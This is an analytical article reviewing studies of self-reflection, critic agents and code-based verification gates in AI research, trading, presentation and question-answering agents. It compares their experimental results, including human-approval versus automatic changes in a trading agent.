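Deep verification can go wrong when the agent takes an assumption out of context. The paper's example is a hypothesis about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. It proposes that stress in a cell chemically alters two proteins, Nup98 and Nup62, which then trap a third protein at the entrance to the cell's nucleus. The hypothesis depends on stress altering those two proteins, but in the deep verification the agent checked a more general assumption that was easier to confirm, that stress can alter proteins in such ways. It found strong support for that, without naming any sources. In the full review, the agent had kept the names of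 the two proteins and concluded that stress might not target them, so the idea needed an experiment.

The agent can also answer its own objections too generously. When it reviewed a plan to treat leukaemia with the drug reparixin, it asked why blocking a single pathway should be enough against a disease known for becoming resistant to such treatments. It then conceded that many patients would probably need a combination of drugs, but treated this as a reason to do the study, which it said was designed to find this out.

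The Reflection agent reviews hypotheses but cannot edit them. The program saves its reviews, and the Ranking agent reads them when it compares two hypotheses, with instructions to ignore any scores because they may not be comparable. A Meta-review agent summarises the most common criticisms, and the program adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. According to the paper, reviews also filter out bad hypotheses, but the published pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, sends every reviewed hypothesis to the tournament. In that outline, the run ends when it reaches a limit on the number of hypotheses or on matches per hypothesis, regardless of the reviews.

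### One hypothesis, from review to laboratory

Gottweis and colleagues published the full review of one hypothesis that they later tested. The hypothesis was that the compound KIRA6 could treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells deal with badly folded proteins. The system's rationale was that leukaemia cells with a mutation called FLT3-ITD make proteins quickly, so blocking IRE1α should harm them most. The system recommended testing KIRA6 on MOLM-13, a line of laboratory cells with that mutation.

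The reviewer listed seven assumptions and rated most of them plausible. One was that KIRA6 would block IRE1α in MOLM-13 cells, though the reviewer had no direct evidence of this. Another was that the compound would harm leukaemia cells more than healthy ones, which it flagged for careful investigation. It rated the compound's safety as unknown. On novelty, it found that other researchers had already targeted IRE1α in AML, but that none of the abstracts it had retrieved mentioned KIRA6. It recommended testing the hypothesis.

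The table shows the concentration of KIRA6, in nanomoles per litre, that inhibited each cell type by half. A lower figure means the cells were more sensitive.

| Cells | Concentration | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 | 0.06 times |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 | 0.8 times |
| TK6 (control, not AML) | 180 | 1 |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 | 4.8 times |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 | 9.7 times |

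The main prediction failed. MOLM-13 was the least sensitive of the five, and a dose high enough to affect it would have harmed the control cells first, so the reviewer was right to doubt the compound's selectivity. The promising result came from KG-1a, which was 18 times as sensitive as the control. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the compound may work best on immature, stem-like leukaemia cells, which is not what the system proposed.

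The reviewer had advised testing more cell lines, and without those tests the researchers would have missed the KG-1a result. But the hypothesis already included a plan to test more cell lines, which, according to its text, was added because of feedback on an earlier version. So criticism may have improved the proposal once, before the reviewer repeated much the same advice. That advice would also suit almost any proposal to test a drug on one cell line.

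Its criticism about safety was more specific but had no visible effect. The paper defines a repurposing candidate as an existing drug with an established safety profile. KIRA6 had not been through clinical trials, and the reviewer noted the lack of safety data, yet the hypothesis remained among the system's leading candidates. The experts who chose compounds for the laboratory selected it too. Choosing it did no harm in a test on cells, but the reviewer had found a reason the proposal did not fit the task, and nothing in the process required anyone to act on it.

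Two of the review's own citations are also wrong in the published output. For example, it cites source 7 on toxicity, but source 7 in its list is about the breakdown of a mutant protein. The toxicity page, from a commercial testing laboratory, is source 8. A ledger of retrieved addresses would not catch either error.

### What the Co-Scientist experiments measured

Most of the evidence on Co-Scientist is about the whole system rather than its reflection agent. Ratings rose during runs on 203 research goals, but the system's own Ranking agent decided the matches behind those ratings. In a blind comparison on 11 goals, biomedical experts gave Co-Scientist the best average rank of four systems. The lead was small, since its average rank was 2.36 and the mean across four systems is always 2.5.

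Researchers tested KIRA6 and two other compounds from the same batch in the laboratory, and the other two had little effect on MOLM-13 cells. In an earlier batch, three of five drugs inhibited leukaemia cells. Experts chose the compounds in both batches, and the researchers did not test any that the Reflection agent had advised against, so the results can't show whether its reviews separated good hypotheses from bad ones.

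Gottweis and colleagues tested the Reflection agent with and without web search, using 200 ideas from recently published biology papers. A good reviewer should have rated these ideas as unoriginal because they were already in print. The agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it, so search helped the agent recognise published ideas. But the test included no new ideas, so a reviewer that called everything unoriginal would have done even better, and the test didn't measure how often the agent would wrongly rate a new idea as unoriginal.

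The same problem affects the test of correctness, in which search raised the average score from 7.4 to 8.46. All the ideas counted as correct, so the reviewer may have become more accurate or may just have started giving everything higher scores. A better measure is the AUC, which is how often a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, search raised the AUC only from 0.643 to 0.651.

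On ideas based on the biology papers, the full review had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing. With guidance from the Meta-review agent, the AUC rose to 0.597. These comparisons covered mostly highly ranked ideas, which are harder to tell apart. The model was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model might do much better. Still, the results suggest that the reviewer was much better at finding earlier work than at judging whether a new idea was right.

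None of the reported experiments tests Co-Scientist without the Reflection agent. The simplest such test would keep the number of hypotheses and matches the same but hide the Reflection agent's reviews from the other agents. Experts could then compare the winning hypotheses from both versions without knowing which version produced them.

### AllPath's nightly review

AllPath's reviewer has less freedom to act but receives the results of its earlier decisions. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026. One account trades simulated money at live market prices, and another mirrors the operator's real holdings without placing orders. Each trading strategy is a file with a written argument for the investment and a set of rules, such as selling all the shares if the price falls below $170. Ordinary code checks the rules against market prices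 during the day.

After the market closes, Claude Opus 5 reviews the day in a separate session. It starts from a code-generated briefing that contains the day's trades and prices, changes in positions, pending proposals and the full text of every strategy, so the model doesn't have to remember or reconstruct the facts. It can then investigate with tools that read market data and records, for up to 12 rounds by default. This limit covers the whole session. An early version allowed another full set of rounds when the model had to correct a badly formatted report, but a code review caught the bug before release.

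The session ends with a report. The model can also add to the system's long-term notes and propose changes to a strategy, but it has no tool for placing orders or approving proposals. A proposal can change only the strategy's investment argument and rules, not whether the strategy is on or whether its trades need a person's approval. Code rejects a proposal if anyone has edited the strategy since the model read it.

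AllPath saves the transcript of each session, including every tool call, so the operator can see what the model looked up. All 52 sessions in the study produced a usable report. Zhang and Li did not record what the sessions cost.

The first revision fixed a real mistake in a strategy for Nvidia shares. The strategy was supposed to stop buying once the shares made up a certain percentage of the account. Its rules gave one limit as 12, meaning 12%, but the program expressed percentages as decimals, so the limit should have been written as 0.12. Every possible holding was below 12, so the limit had no effect. The model detected the mismatch and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved. A format check would have missed the mistake because the faulty rule was valid code.

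### With and without human approval

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change that the nightly review proposed. For the next five weeks, AllPath applied each change automatically if it passed the code checks.

| | Human approval, 11–27 August | Automatic, 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Changes applied | 4 | 56 |
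| Rejected by the operator | 2 | No approval step |
| Rejected by the code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Time to a decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes |

Both rejected proposals came after share prices had risen. The strategies were set to buy after a fall, but the model proposed buying some shares nearer the current price. The operator expected semiconductor shares to fall again and preferred to wait. Both proposals passed the code checks, since the disagreement was about the market.

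The automatic changes added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were copies of a rule about selling options, which the model had added to four strategies on the same night. Zhang and Li conclude that human review still happened, but later. The figures fit that conclusion, although the operator may have removed some rules while reorganising a strategy, not because the rules were bad.

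The two periods are not a controlled comparison, because market conditions changed and part of the increase in proposals came from the second account, which began its own nightly reviews in September. On the first account alone, the model made 32 changes in five weeks, more than twice the earlier weekly rate. In those five weeks, the operator also approved 53 of 57 changes proposed in chat. The operator took part in the conversations that produced these proposals, so the approval rate doesn't show that they were better.

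Zhang, the first of the paper's two authors, is also the operator whose judgement the study examines. No real money was at risk, and the paper does not report investment returns. The study can show what kinds of change each check stopped, but not which arrangement led to better decisions.

Both the model and the code missed some of the worst problems. Four strategies had the status "draft" for days before the operator noticed, and during that time the program was not monitoring them and their safeguards against losses were inactive. In another incident, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded orders that did not exist. A briefing based on those records would have repeated the error. The operator found the error by reading the trading journal, and the code now treats a missing order number as a failure.

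Waiting for human approval was a problem when a price was moving. The model's notes include a rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 that resulted in a sale at $1,038. According to the notes, the wait for approval caused the lower price. This kind of delay matters much less for a change to a long-term strategy.

### Model, evidence and power

None of the three projects has tested whether a different model would make a better critic. In Co-Scientist, the same family of models wrote and reviewed the hypotheses, so the reviewer may have found the mechanism for KIRA6 plausible for the same reasons that the Generation agent proposed it. In AllPath, later sessions of the same model reviewed rules that earlier sessions had written. They removed only one pair of the 19 new rules, while the operator removed 11. The operator also had opinions about the market that the model did not share, so using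 the same model doesn't fully explain the difference. LexisNexis could test this in Protégé, which has models from several companies, by comparing critics from different companies on the same drafts.

The evidence for giving a reviewer new information is stronger, at least for judging novelty, where search made a large difference. AllPath's reviewer also receives information about what happened after its rules took effect. But Co-Scientist's run ends before the laboratory work begins, and a badly drafted contract may not cause trouble until a dispute years later. In those settings, the reviewer can't wait for the outcome, so it needs outside evidence such as published experiments or the parties' correspondence.

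How much a reviewer can change matters most when its criticism is wrong. Co-Scientist limits the damage by keeping the original hypothesis and making the revised one compete with it. LexisNexis's reflection agent redrafts the document, so a mistaken criticism could remove a sound clause. A lawyer would notice the missing clause more easily if the system showed the earlier draft and the reason for each change.

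AllPath keeps old versions of its strategies, but the operator has to notice a bad change before undoing it. Zhang and Li's figures suggest that the system could apply changes to the conditions of existing rules immediately but ask for approval before adding a rule. The automatic revisions changed existing conditions 67 times, and nobody restored an earlier value, although prices had sometimes moved too far for the old value to be useful. More than half of the new rules were gone by the end.

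## Research agents revising their own reports

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether a language model can improve its own draft by criticizing and revising it without outside help. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, using a different prompt for each step and no extra training. Examples included making a chatbot's reply more engaging and making code run faster. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task, received a score from an evaluator, wrote down what had gone wrong and kept the note for its next attempt. According to *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), Reflexion did better on simulated household tasks than ReAct, a simpler design that alternates reasoning with actions.

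Later in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues had models correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. According to the summary in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), scores fell on every benchmark.

Differences in set-up explain much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues pointed out that Reflexion had relied on the correct answers for its feedback. If a model tries again only when its answer is wrong, extra attempts can only help. Without the correct answers, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also criticised the prompts in Self-Refine, since a better first prompt might have achieved as much as the revision did. The tasks differed too. There are many ways to make a reply more engaging, but a reasoning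 problem usually has one right answer.

When an agent revises a research report, it can nearly always add a useful point, but it can also drop or distort a fact that was right in the first draft.

### Reflection against feedback on the research

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 50 research tasks. For each task, experts had written a rubric averaging about 40 criteria for a good report. GPT-5.2 judged which criteria each report met. Three models wrote the reports, all running in LangChain's open-source Open Deep Research system.

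Each model then revised its first report under two conditions. In the self-reflection condition, it received the report and one instruction: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." In the other, it received feedback on gaps in its research.

GPT-4.1 produced this feedback by reviewing which criteria the report had met and failed, and grouping them by topic. The criteria a report meets can help explain its failures. If it describes a law in general terms but misses the main provisions, the agent probably found the topic and didn't read far enough. If it doesn't mention the law at all, the agent may never have searched for it. GPT-4.1 also received information on whether the report had used suitable sources, but not its scores for writing and formatting. It then wrote a short message about where to look and what kind of evidence to seek. Its instructions prohibited it from giving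 the missing facts or naming the documents that contained them.

For a report on deepfake detection, for example, the message said that the account of the regulations was too general and that the agent should work from the legislation itself. The revised report gave the formal identifier of the EU's AI Act, the relevant article and the compliance date. The report's score rose from 50 to 79 out of 100, although the agent dropped a statistic about harm to women that was in the first draft.

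The table shows the average scores, and how many criteria each model gained and lost across the 50 reports.

| Model | First draft | After self-reflection | Gained / lost | After feedback on research gaps | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 174 / 112 | 53.1 | 393 / 126 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 158 / 145 | 56.2 | 374 / 166 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 199 / 198 | 65.4 | 301 / 166 |

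The models lost similar numbers of criteria in both conditions. The feedback helped because they gained far more.

This is a generous test of feedback, because GPT-4.1 based its feedback on the same rubric that the judge used for scoring. A user's request doesn't come with a rubric, so a reflection agent would have to find the gaps itself. Still, the result shows that the models could do better research after being told where their reports were weak.

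Even good feedback failed when the agent couldn't find the evidence. In a financial analysis of the exchange operator CME Group, the agent was advised to use quarterly filings. It found one of the two cash-flow figures it needed and declared the second unavailable, so the calculations that depended on the second figure failed. In the rewrite, it also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and left a $500 million debt out of the list. The score fell from 14 to 10.

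### Two repairs and two new faults

Suppose a rubric for the traffic agent's report has ten criteria, and its first draft meets six.

| Criteria | First draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| States the 12% figure; cites the evaluation; gives the second city's traffic; estimates the effect there | Met | Met |
| Explains that 12% is relative to a forecast; limits it to the charging zone | Not met | Met |
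| Gives the year of the measurement; reports the change in bus use | Met | Not met |
| Explains how the second city differs; gives a range for the estimate | Not met | Not met |
| Total met | 6 | 6 |

The agent has fixed two faults and introduced two others, so the score is still six. A user who asked for the two corrections would find both and might not notice what was missing. Drafts with the same score can also differ in quality, since misreading the forecast is a worse error than omitting bus use. Many rubrics give criteria different weights for this reason.

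Percentages can hide this kind of balance. The agent repaired half of its unmet criteria (two of four) and broke only a third of those it had met (two of six), which sounds like progress. If a draft meets a share *m* of the criteria, and a revision repairs a share *g* of the unmet ones and breaks a share *l* of the met ones, the share it meets changes by

*g*(1 − *m*) − *l* × *m*.

This is zero when *m* = *g* / (*g* + *l*). When *m* is above that threshold, a revision does more harm than good. In the example, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333), or 60%, which is where the draft started.

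When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reflected on its reports and revised them, the revisions met 26% of the criteria the first drafts had missed but failed 16% of those the drafts had met. At these rates, gains and losses cancel out when a draft meets 62% of the criteria, which is the share the first drafts already met.

Self-reflection may have done little more than produce a second draft, because LangChain's system plans, searches and writes the whole report again for every revision. Two independent drafts of the same average quality would meet different criteria, and the gains and losses would roughly cancel. Testing this would have required asking for a new report without showing the agent the old one, which Sabharwal and colleagues didn't do.

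In another round, with new feedback on the revised reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 4 more points, GPT-4.1-mini gained 1, and GPT-4.1 lost 5. By then GPT-4.1's reports met 60% of the criteria, above its break-even level of 54% for that round. That level was low because its revisions broke 24% of the criteria its reports had met, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The two models also differed in how much they kept. In the third version, GPT-4.1 reused 27% of its cited web addresses and almost none of its wording, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reused 54% of its addresses and about a quarter of its wording. All the models had instructions to keep whatever was still valid. Keeping more text is a plausible explanation for avoiding losses, but three models are too few to show that it prevents them.

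GPT-4.1's reports were more likely to get worse in the last round if they had scored well in the one before. Sabharwal and colleagues suggest that good reports have less room to improve and more room to decline. Chance would also produce some of this pattern, since a report that scored well partly through luck will tend to score lower next time.

### What agents lose when users ask for changes

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five research agents, including products from OpenAI and Perplexity, on 266 questions. They used the same one-sentence instruction to reflect, as well as simulated user requests. Some requests were for a change of format, such as a summary at the top. Others were for one missing piece of content, which a program picked at random from the criteria the report had failed.

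The agents fully met the requested criterion at least 90% of the time, but the same revisions damaged 24% to 39% of the criteria that the first draft had covered, depending on the agent. Revisions for format requests, which shouldn't affect content, damaged 14% to 28%, and revisions from self-reflection damaged 9% to 21%. These figures count a fall from full to partial coverage as damage, so they are not directly comparable with the losses in Sabharwal and colleagues' experiment.

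The paper's summary gives a loss of 16% to 27%, which matches the range of the agents' averages over the three kinds of feedback. The worst agent's average is 27.5%, and Chen and colleagues changed the upper figure to 28% in a November update. The summary applies this range to "previously covered content and citation quality", but the percentage measures only content.

A separate measure, the share of cited claims that the sources supported, fell for most agents and most kinds of feedback. Perplexity's agent did worst, returning a report with no citations 68% of the time when told to reflect. A program could catch this by counting the citations before and after the revision.

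As in Sabharwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1-mini running in LangChain's system improved slightly with self-reflection. The gain was 2.4 points in one experiment and about 3.6 in the other. No other agent in either experiment clearly benefited. A second pass may therefore help a weaker model a little, perhaps because it can build on what the first draft found.

Over several rounds, the agents also undid their earlier repairs. After three rounds of content requests, Perplexity's reports satisfied only 66% of the requests made so far, although the agent could see them all.

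Making three requests in a single round worked better than making one request in each of three rounds. The table shows the percentage of the rubric that the report covered under each approach, on a subset of 75 questions.

| Agent | First draft | Three rounds, one request each | One round, three requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 50 | 59 | 64 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 59 | 53 | 69 |
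| LangChain Open Deep Research | 51 | 57 | 59 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 47 | 47 | 59 |
| DR Tulu | 50 | 60 | 66 |

All five agents did better with one round of revision, which gave them fewer chances to damage the rest of the report. Each revision also did less damage when it addressed more requests. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that specific feedback leads to more aggressive editing. An agent given a single request may instead rewrite the whole report around it, but nobody has tested this.

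### Editing plans and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the agents. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step editing plan, with instructions to leave everything else alone. In the second, a different model made the changes, with a search tool but no deep research system.

The plan and the separate reviser both helped with requests for content. For OpenAI's agent, the share of covered criteria that a revision damaged fell from 30% to 16% with the plan and to 11% with the reviser. For DR Tulu, an open research agent, it fell from 26% to 14% and 10%. With the reviser, both agents' reports covered 5 to 6 points more of the rubric than the first drafts. Improvements were much smaller for requests about format, and the revised reports still covered slightly less of the rubric than the first drafts.

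Citations remained a problem. When OpenAI's agent revised its own reports, the share of cited claims with support fell by 22 points. The drop was 26 points with the plan and 30 with the separate reviser. The reviser preserved a report's content better than the evidence for it, so a reader who compared only the text would miss the loss of support.

Chen and colleagues conclude that prompts and a separate reviser aren't enough, and that agents need different training or software. Changing the software may be easier. It could let the agent replace only the passages a criticism concerns and keep every other sentence with its citation. The agent would then have to justify a deletion, whereas an agent that rewrites from scratch can lose a fact just by not mentioning it again.

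The size of the losses may be out of date, because most of the models in both experiments date from 2025 and none was a current frontier model. Chen and colleagues also ran OpenAI's stronger o3 version on ten questions, where it damaged 19% of covered criteria after a content request and 5% after self-reflection. Ten questions are too few to compare it reliably with the other agents.

### An instruction that changed nothing

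Newer models may already review their work without being told to. Shi and Zhang (2026) tested this in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* by running Claude Opus 4.6 on FoamBench, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent sets up a fluid simulation from a written description. A task counts as a success if the computed result is close enough to a reference solution.

The agent succeeded in 106 cases. With an added instruction to reflect on its files before running the simulation, it again succeeded in 106. Researchers often credited reflection with a large share of the success of earlier systems of this kind. Shi and Zhang argue that the instruction is redundant because current models already reread and check their files.

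The experiment doesn't isolate the model's habit of checking its work unprompted, because the ordinary prompt already required much checking. The agent had to compare its plan with a tutorial point by point before writing any file, check that the files agreed with one another, and change its approach if the same error came up three times. The result shows that a general instruction to reflect added nothing to this detailed checklist. To test the habit itself, the researchers would have to remove the checklist as well.

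There was also little room for improvement, since only four cases failed without the instruction and fixing all four would have raised the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points. Each version ran only once, so a difference of one or two cases could easily be chance. The paper doesn't say whether the same four cases failed both times, so individual results may have changed even though the totals were equal, as in the ten-criterion example.

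Reflection may still have reduced the number of runs the agent needed. The agent could run OpenFOAM, the simulation software, up to ten times per case, reading the log after each run and correcting its files. An instruction to reflect might have prevented errors that the agent would otherwise have fixed in later runs, leaving the final success rate unchanged. Counting the runs in each version would show whether it did. A stricter limit on runs would also leave more room for reflection to improve the success rate, since only 79 cases succeeded within two runs.

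Shi and Zhang attribute the rise from 79 to 106 to repair based on the logs. That probably overstates the effect of repair, because some of the harder cases need more than two runs even if the agent makes no mistakes. But the agent can learn things from a log that it can't learn from rereading its files, such as that the simulation failed to converge.

### Looking at the finished slide

Despite the negative results, reflection may help when it brings new evidence about the work. *DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with presentations. Its agent writes each slide as HTML, the code behind web pages. When reading the code, the agent can easily miss that a text box runs off the slide or that a caption covers a picture, so the system lets it turn the code into an image, look at the slide as an audience would and correct what it finds. A similar tool checks the manuscript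 before the design stage by counting the slides, detecting the language and looking for missing image files.

The researchers compared versions with and without these inspections on 128 tasks. Code checked whether each presentation had the required length, language and format, while GPT-5 graded its content and style. Without inspections, the average score fell from 4.44 to 4.32 out of 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 4.19 to 3.82 with a small model they had trained for the job. The small model was trained on examples that included inspections, which may be one reason its score fell further.

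The separate scores suggest that the slide count may have helped as much as the images. For both models, about half of the total loss was in the score for meeting requirements on length, language and format. With Gemini 3 Pro, the style score fell by only 0.06, although looking at the slides should matter most for style. Both the count and the images gave the agent information about its work that it had not produced itself.

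New information helps an agent correct its work only if it reveals the fault. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reflected on its research reports, it visited 44% more web pages than it had for the first drafts, but its score still fell slightly. An agent can see overlapping text in a picture of a slide, but reading another article about congestion charges doesn't show the traffic agent that it has misread the evaluation.

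Having a separate critic examine the evidence also made a difference. In preparing training examples, Zheng and colleagues compared the agent's own checks with those of a critic that saw the inspection results and the work, but not the agent's reasoning. Both used Gemini 3 Pro. Across 300 runs, the critic reported 308 layout faults and the agent 212. The critic also reported 101 cases of slides failing to display properly, compared with the agent's 43.

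The researchers didn't report how many of these faults were real, so the critic may also have raised more false alarms. But a small model trained on 300 examples with the critic's comments improved by 0.20 points, compared with 0.12 for one trained on examples without them, which suggests many of the comments were useful. The researchers left the critic out of the finished system because it would add to the cost and an agent doesn't always act on a critic's comments.

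## Checks after each step in VReAct and Vestrum

Afoud and Wu proposed VReAct in September 2026 as a redesign of ReAct that prevents an agent from ignoring a critic's verdict. In ReAct, one model chooses each action and also decides when the work is good enough. VReAct uses ordinary code to set how many steps and retries the agent gets and when it stops.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gives a reason to have code control when an agent stops searching. Its agents, mostly small models, often kept searching after judging their results useless. Stating the stopping rule in the prompt only partly helped. Even when the agents were shown a running count of useless results, they didn't use it to decide when to stop.

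VReAct takes its structure from the V-model in software engineering, which pairs each level of a specification with a test at the same level. It has separate checks for each step's result, for whether the results fit together, and for the final answer, so a rejection shows which level to redo. At each level, checks written in code run first, and a model judges only the results that pass them.

If the retries run out, the program reports the failure instead of rewording the step into an easier one. Afoud and Wu think such rewording leads agents to make up values. For example, if the traffic agent couldn't find a figure for the whole city, it would have to report that instead of using the charging zone's figure.

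### A four-part question and eighteen gates

Eleven gates check the plan. It must be readable by the program, have an acceptable length and a proper final step, and contain no duplicate subtasks. A subtask can't refer to itself, to a later subtask or to one that doesn't exist (a dangling reference). Each subtask must state what type of result would complete it, and any tool it names must exist. The last two gates apply only to arithmetic questions.

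Seven gates check answers. They reject a missing answer, an empty one, a non-answer, a tool's error message, a result of the wrong type, and a choice not listed in the question. An optional gate checks that the answer appears in something the agent retrieved, much like the quotation check in a citation ledger.

One question in the pilot study began with the birthplace of a man called Ignacio Esparza. The model's plan passed the gates and produced these results:

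| Subtask | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the region where Ignacio Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Jalisco, Mexico | Yes |
| 2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia | No |
| 3. Find the explorer of the east coast of the region in result 2 | Lieutenant James Cook | No |
| 4. Find the navigator named in result 3 | None | No answer |

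The gates would catch many simpler mistakes. If subtask 3 had referred to the result of a fifth subtask, the program would have rejected the plan before the first search. If the agent had given a year as Esparza's birthplace, the type gate would have rejected it. But the first three results all had the right type and appeared in retrieved paragraphs, so they passed.

Subtask 3 treats Caviglia, a person, as a region. A gate that checked whether each subtask's output type matches the type the next subtask needs would catch this without calling a model. The mismatch is already visible in the plan's wording, so the gate could run before the first search. It would miss a wrong region returned by subtask 2, because the types would then agree, and catching that error would need a judge.

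### The pilot study

Afoud and Wu tested five questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require facts from several paragraphs. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, about four of them relevant. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for every role, usually with a limit of 12 steps.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed | Model calls per scored run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
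| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| ReAct with planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 13.0 |
| Gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Gates and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Gates, planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 14.8 |

The eight correct runs out of ten represent only four correctly answered questions out of five, because the second pass repeated the first exactly. The paper also reports identical passes for the version with gates and a planner, but that version had one correct run out of ten, and two identical passes would give an even number.

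The improvement may come from three "guards" that the versions with gates also had, rather than from the gates themselves. One guard refuses to run an identical tool call twice. When plain ReAct ran without a step limit, it repeated the same call until the provider cut it off, so this guard alone might have fixed the problem. Afoud and Wu plan to test the guards and gates separately. In exploratory runs with larger models, plain ReAct stopped and answered, so part of the benefit may be limited to small models.

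Planning made the results worse. When four subtasks share a budget of 12 steps, each gets three, just enough to search, read and answer. When the plan judge was on, it rejected every plan because the plan couldn't guarantee that one search result would match another, which no plan could do. The program then treated the question as a single task and did as well as the version without a planner. In the two runs with the judge off, the agent followed its plan, used 23 model calls on average and found no answer. Although the judge's objection was unreasonable, it kept the agent from following plans that would probably have failed.

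The gates made no model calls. They rejected 24 results, and in eight cases the agent then gave a different answer that passed. The paper calls these corrections, although its definition doesn't require the new answer to be right. The answer judges rejected three answers, and one of these rejections led to a correction. In that case, the agent had returned a literal placeholder, which all seven answer gates had let through. A gate for this error then took only three lines of code. Afoud and Wu recommend using judges during development to find errors that gates can catch, and keeping judges at run time for questions of meaning.

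The pilot recorded no false rejections, but it could hardly have revealed any. The judge's three rejections were of intermediate results for which the test provides no correct answers, and no version produced a wrong final answer for a check to catch. The version with gates but no planner found all the relevant paragraphs for only one of its five questions. At least three of its four correct answers rested on incomplete evidence, so a strict judge might have rejected them.

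The pilot left out the middle level, which checks whether results fit together, and a memory that stores only verified results. Afoud and Wu want to test the middle level on software, where a change can pass its own test and break the rest of the program. They also haven't tested a judge stronger than the agent. The pilot's judges used the same model and evidence as the agent, which is close to the self-criticism that rarely helped the research agents.

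### A gate that was wrong 40 times out of 42

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a larger test that did measure false rejections. GPT-4o mini handled requests for a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that breaks the airline's rules. Gates in code checked each booking change before it took effect. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

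They also compared each blocked command with the correct sequence of actions for the task. The table covers the four gates in the main test and a fifth that they excluded from that test.

| Gate | Correct blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record it is changing? | 70 | 20 |
| Basic-economy rule (not in the main test) | 15 | 3 |
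| Does the passenger count stay the same? | 9 | 0 |
| Does the change follow the baggage rules? | 2 | 40 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. Removing any one of the other four gates raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points, although differences this small could be due to chance. A badly written deterministic check makes the same mistake every time, as the baggage gate shows.

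Even when a gate correctly blocks an action, the agent can still fail the task. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five runs. Gates also had no added benefit in a retail simulation, where the tools already rejected forbidden commands.

### The checks Vestrum kept and dropped

Afoud and Wu chose where to put their checks, whereas Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, left much of that choice to an automated search. Vestrum reads the logs of failed runs, proposes changes to the software around an agent, and keeps those that improve results on a few development tasks. The paper, also from September, lists the self-checks that the search tried, including those that failed. For each of four kinds of task, the table shows one check that the search kept and one that it dropped.

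| Task | Check | Result in development | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an agent's past work | Compare each note with its source record when writing it | Repaired 17 of the 18 notes examined | Yes |
| | Recheck every finished answer against the raw record | Repaired 5 answers, broke 9 | No |
| Questions about long conversations | Check claims against retrieved passages when combining partial answers | 79.6% correct, against 76.3–77.0% for two alternatives | Yes |
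| | Audit every finished answer | Improved 2 answers, worsened 6 | No |
| Discovering hidden rules by experiment | Test a proposed rule against logged observations before committing to it | Score rose from 26.7 to 33.3, along with other changes | Yes |
| | Hold back the answer until the evidence is varied enough (a "sufficiency gate") | Score fell from 36.7 to 26.7 | No |
| Command-line work | Require a test and a statement of what must stay true before the first edit | Kept as part of a set of four changes | Yes |
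| | Stop the agent once per session when it tries to finish | Acted once, changed nothing | No |

Parashar and colleagues conclude that results should be checked before later work relies on them. The case for this is strongest with notes, because a false note can spoil every answer that uses it, so one repair may prevent several errors. An auditor of finished answers can fix only one answer at a time and may make a good one worse. In three of the six conversation answers that got worse, the auditor had replaced a correct answer with a hedge.

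But acting early isn't enough for a check to help. The sufficiency gate also acted before the agent committed to an answer, and it held back answers in every development episode. Requiring a ledger before the agent's first edit brought no gain either. The difference may be what the agent can do after a rejection. It can try to explain a specific observation that contradicts a rule, but it can't learn which rule is right from a demand for more varied evidence. An early version of the kept gate had the same problem. With that gate alone, the agent committed to an answer in only two of six episodes, compared with five of six when it also had tables of its observations.

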